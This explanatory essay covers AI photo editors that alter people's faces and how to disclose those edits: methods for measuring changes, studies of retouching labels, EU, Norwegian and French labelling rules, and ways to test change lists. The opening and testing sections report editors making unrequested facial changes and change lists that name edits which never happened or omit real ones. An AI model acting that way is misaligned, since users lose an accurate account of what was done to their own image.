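If a language model bases its list of changes on the instructions it gave the image generator, it will describe the edit it requested, which may differ from the one the generator made. When Mischa Anouk Smith's boyfriend asked for a dalmatian, the editor added one but also changed her teeth and cheekbones. A list based on the instructions would have mentioned only the dalmatian.

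A list of changes based on the request can also report edits that never happened. In the audit by Seo and colleagues, Step1X-Edit sometimes made little or none of the requested change.

A developer could give both pictures to a vision-language model and ask what changed. This is better because the model works from the actual result, but it may still misjudge faces. In the same audit, model judges reported far more skin lightening than human raters did. Wrongly telling a woman that the edit lightened her skin could upset her.

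The safest method is to measure the changes and let the language model do only the wording. Software would compare the pictures as follows.

1. It lines up the two pictures, so that a small shift or crop doesn't look like a new face.
2. It uses the background to estimate the adjustment of light and colour, T.
3. It applies T to the whole original, which gives a prediction of how she would look if only the light had changed.
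4. It subtracts the prediction from the edited picture.

remaining change = edited − T(original)

In the invented readings for the dim selfie, about 6 points of skin lightness would remain, so the list should show that the editor lightened her skin as well as the room. The software would measure her jaw and apparent age separately. The language model turns these results into sentences without adding anything.

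If a new background makes it impossible to estimate T, the list should say that the software couldn't check her skin colour. Otherwise, she would probably assume it hadn't changed.

Listing an unwanted change is a poor substitute for rejecting the picture. Lists are more useful for retouching the user asked for, where they need to know how far the model went, and for small unwanted changes that remain in the picture.

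### Labels on retouched pictures

Researchers have tested disclosure to viewers mainly on fashion and advertising images. In a typical experiment, women see pictures of thin models, some labeled as retouched, and then rate their own bodies. Sarah McComb and Jennifer Mills reviewed 15 such experiments in *A systematic review on the effects of media disclaimers* (2019).

Eleven of the 15 experiments found that labels did not reduce body dissatisfaction, according to YFile, the university's news site. Three found a medium-sized benefit and one found a small to medium harm. This count gives small and large studies equal weight, and an experiment can miss a small benefit. *Labels to prevent the detrimental effects of media on body image* (2020), a later review and meta-analysis, calls the findings on labels "divergent". But if labels offered strong and reliable protection, more than three of the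 experiments should have found it.

Warning labels may have harmed vulnerable women. The labels increased dissatisfaction among women who already disliked their bodies and had adopted thinness as their own ideal. YFile also reports that women with restrictive eating habits ate fewer calories after seeing a model with a warning label than after seeing her without one.

Mills suggests that the picture affects a woman's idea of how she should look even if she knows it is unreal. York University's *Disclaimers on retouched photos don’t solve problem of negative body image* (2019) quotes her as saying, "Once that image hits the brain, it has a profound effect". Similarly, people can envy a film star's face while knowing about the lighting and makeup. Telling viewers that a photo was retouched may therefore not stop them from wanting to look like the model.

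She thinks a specific label does harm because it points to the part of the body that the viewer can't have. Medical Xpress' *Disclaimers on retouched photos don't solve problem of negative body image* (2019) reports her view that people "tend to want what they cannot have."

There is little direct evidence for this. *Reality check* (Bury, Tiggemann and Slater, 2013) tracked the eye movements of 60 women looking at fashion advertisements with no label, a general label or one that named body parts. The women looked at the labels, and in the recordings the specific label seemed to direct their eyes to the part it named. But the number and length of looks at each body area did not differ between the groups. With about 20 women per group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect.

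Another explanation is that labels tell people little they don't already assume. In *Perceptions of A.I.-Enhanced Bodies* (Flores Bravo and Ramenzoni, 2025), 24 young adults judged whether AI had enhanced pictures of bodies. The women suspected AI in half of the unaltered pictures of women. People this suspicious may not learn much from a label, and they may still doubt pictures without one.

Nearly all this research concerns women looking at models, so it can't show how a label would work on a friend's selfie. It does suggest a risk in listing changes, because "I narrowed your nose" also names a body part, and it is the reader's own. Saying "narrowed" instead of "corrected" can make the message less hurtful, since "corrected" implies a fault.

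### A label on a headshot

A viewer may also want a label for a reason unrelated to body image. An employer or a date may want to know whether the picture looks like the person in it, and she may worry about what they will think of her if they see a label.

Long, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Perceptions of AI-Generated Profile Pictures*, tested this on 817 American adults. They collected stock photos of 12 people and used the app Remini to generate a professional-looking headshot of each. They paired each AI headshot with a real professional photo of the same person.

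The researchers randomly assigned participants to see either AI pictures or real ones. They also randomly varied the caption, which said either that an AI tool had generated the image from real photos or that a company called Stunning Headshots LLC had taken it. About half the participants therefore got false captions, which let the researchers separate the effect of the picture from the effect of what people believed about it.

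Each participant rated three pictures. The quality scale ran from 1 to 7 and included whether the photo seemed accurate and suitable for professional use. The scales for the person ran from 1 to 9. These are the average effects:

| Rating | AI picture instead of real photo | AI caption instead of photographer's credit |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the picture | +0.21 (p = 0.005) | −0.15 (p = 0.041) |
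| Social attractiveness of the person | +0.11 (p = 0.31) | −0.02 (p = 0.86) |
| Trustworthiness of the person | +0.12 (p = 0.31) | −0.05 (p = 0.66) |

The AI caption made the picture seem slightly worse but had no clear effect on opinions of the person. Given the margin of error, the caption could have lowered trustworthiness ratings by up to about 0.27 points on average, which would be small on a nine-point scale.

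Long and colleagues explain this with warranting theory, which holds that people give less weight to information about someone if that person could easily have shaped it. An AI caption makes the photo less convincing as a photo, but viewers still judge the person mainly by the face.

They also conclude that a labelled AI headshot keeps a modest advantage in quality over a professional photo. But the net difference is about 0.06 points (0.21 − 0.15), well within the margin of error, so it would be safer to say that the two were about equal.

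The effect of a label may depend on how much viewers think they know about AI, which the averages don't show. Participants who said they knew little about AI rated both the picture and the person lower when the caption mentioned AI, while those who said they knew a lot rated them higher. The researchers hadn't planned this analysis, and they asked about AI knowledge only after people had rated the pictures, so the finding needs to be replicated.

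The study is encouraging for someone with a retouched selfie, but its evidence is indirect. The pictures were newly generated rather than edited, and the researchers chose ones that looked acceptably like the person. The caption didn't mention specific changes such as a smaller nose or lighter skin. The survey supplied the caption, so the study doesn't show how people react when they discover an undisclosed edit. Remini's pictures also date from 2023 or earlier, and today's generated pictures are more convincing.

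The result also suggests that labeling a beautified face wouldn't do much to cancel its halo effect if strangers still judge mainly by the face after reading the label.

### What the law requires

Norway and France regulate retouching in commerce. Since July 2022, Norway's Marketing Control Act has required a standard label on advertising, including paid posts by influencers, if retouching has changed a person's body shape, size or skin. Marist Poll's *Do Photoshop Disclaimers Work?* says the Norwegian rule covers all edited images, but it doesn't apply to private selfies.

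In France, a decree in force since October 2017 requires the words "Photographie retouchée" on commercial photos of models if software has made their figure thinner or fuller. The decree doesn't cover wrinkles or skin colour, so an advertiser could make a model's face look twenty years younger without a label. A law on commercial influencers, passed in June 2023, also covers changes to the face in their promotional content. Neither rule applies to a private person who isn't promoting anything.

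The EU's AI Act applies more widely because it places some duties on the company that supplies the editor, whatever the picture is for. Article 50 requires these companies to put a machine-readable mark in pictures that their systems generate or manipulate. Businesses and others who use AI professionally must visibly label deep fakes, which the Act defines as realistic AI-generated or manipulated content that would falsely appear authentic.

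Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026. An amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), gave generative systems already on the market until 2 December to start marking their output, and that deadline has now passed.

According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), providers don't have to mark standard editing or changes that don't substantially alter the original. The examples given roughly follow the distinction between editing the photograph and editing the person. Minor cropping, colour correction, sharpening, noise reduction and ordinary lightening need no mark, but changes to someone's skin colour or body shape do, as does "substantial facial modification".

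Retouching in between is harder to classify. The guidelines exempt "non-substantive edits for cosmetic and technical purposes", which probably covers removing a spot. Slightly narrowing a nose might or might not be exempt, and the examples for this rule don't mention wrinkles. The guidelines are not binding, so the EU's Court of Justice may eventually have to decide whether edits like these are substantial.

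The woman with the dim selfie doesn't have to label her picture, because the Act exempts people who use AI for purely personal, non-professional activities. The Commission applies this exemption even to someone who makes deep fakes in a personal capacity and posts them on social media. But if the editor lightened her skin, its provider must still mark the file. A commercial provider outside the EU has the same duty if it offers the editor in the EU.

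If she is a freelancer and the picture is for her business website, the personal exemption may not apply. She would then need a visible label only if the portrait counts as a deep fake. The Commission says that cosmetic adjustments may be too minor for that, depending on the context. It is more definite about products, and its examples of deep fakes include an AI-generated advertisement that makes a product look more appealing than it is.

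Here is how the rules apply to three pictures:

| Picture | Norway and France | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Private selfie, only the light corrected | No label | No mark or label |
| Private selfie, skin also lightened | No label | Provider marks the file; user needn't label it |
| Paid advertisement, model's waist narrowed with AI | Label | Provider marks the file; advertiser labels it if it is a deep fake |

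### What the mark contains

The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) sets out how providers can meet the marking rule. Pictures normally get two layers of marking. One is digitally signed metadata, a record attached to the file that shows whether anyone has tampered with it. The other is an invisible watermark in the picture itself, which is harder to remove.

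The code requires the metadata to record only whether AI generated or manipulated the picture. Providers may add more about the picture's origin if they leave out "privacy-sensitive" information, according to the code as quoted by IPTC (2026), a standards body for the news media. That limit makes sense for portraits. If the metadata in a woman's profile picture recorded that the editor had removed a scar, anyone who downloaded the picture could find out what she had chosen to hide. She should get the detailed list of changes, and viewers should get at most the general mark showing that AI was used.

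Viewers can't tell from the general mark whether the person's face was altered. A provider might mark every picture to be safe, including those in which only the light changed. To use the exemption properly, the provider would have to know that the generator didn't change the face, which requires the same measurements as an accurate list of changes.

Signing the code is voluntary. The European Commission (2026) listed 266 signatories on 18 November, of which 103 had signed the section for providers. They include OpenAI, Google and Black Forest Labs, the maker of the FLUX editors. Alibaba, StepFun and Meitu are not on the list, but the law still applies to any system they supply in the EU.

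Under the Commission's guidelines, the marking duty covers AI systems, including open-source ones, but not free, open-source models published as components for others to build on. A person who downloads such a model to edit selfies at home may therefore get pictures with no mark.

### Testing the list

To test change lists, researchers need pictures in which they know what changed. They could ask retouchers to make known edits to several hundred portraits and change only the light in others. They should then repeat the test on pictures from real editors, using the measurements, because those editors may make changes no retoucher would think of.

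Two figures describe how good a list is:

coverage = real changes that the list names / all measured changes

accuracy = real changes that the list names / all changes that the list names

Suppose the editor brightened the woman's photo, removed the yellow cast, lightened her skin, narrowed her jaw and smoothed her wrinkles. The editor's list of changes includes brightening the photo, removing the yellow cast, softening some lines and removing a spot, but the spot is still there. The list covers 3 of the 5 actual changes, so its coverage is 60%, and 3 of its 4 entries are correct, so its accuracy is 75%.

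Those figures make the list look better than it is, because it names both changes to the photograph but only one of the three changes to her. Researchers should report the two kinds of change separately and break down the results by skin tone and age. They should also count a statement like "enhanced your features" as naming nothing, so that a model can't score well by making claims too vague to contradict.

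An accurate list of changes may still be unhelpful or unkind, and only an experiment with users can show whether it is. Researchers would invite people to edit their own selfies and randomly assign them to get the edited picture alone, with a list of changes, or with a before-and-after view. Everyone would have the same undo buttons, so that an effect of the buttons isn't mistaken for an effect of the list.

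Researchers would record which edits people undo, and ask them to rate their own appearance before the edit, straight afterwards and a week later. About 400 people per group would give an 80% chance of detecting either a rise in undoing from 10% to 17% or a difference of 0.2 standard deviations in self-rated appearance.

A high undo rate could mean that the list showed people changes they didn't want, or that it made them nervous about edits they had liked. The researchers could find out which by asking each person a week later which version they prefer. They should also analyze requested and unrequested edits separately. If people undo the unrequested changes and keep the ones they asked for, the list is working. If they undo everything and feel worse about the facial feature it named, the provider should shorten the list to "I changed your face" and put the details one tap away.
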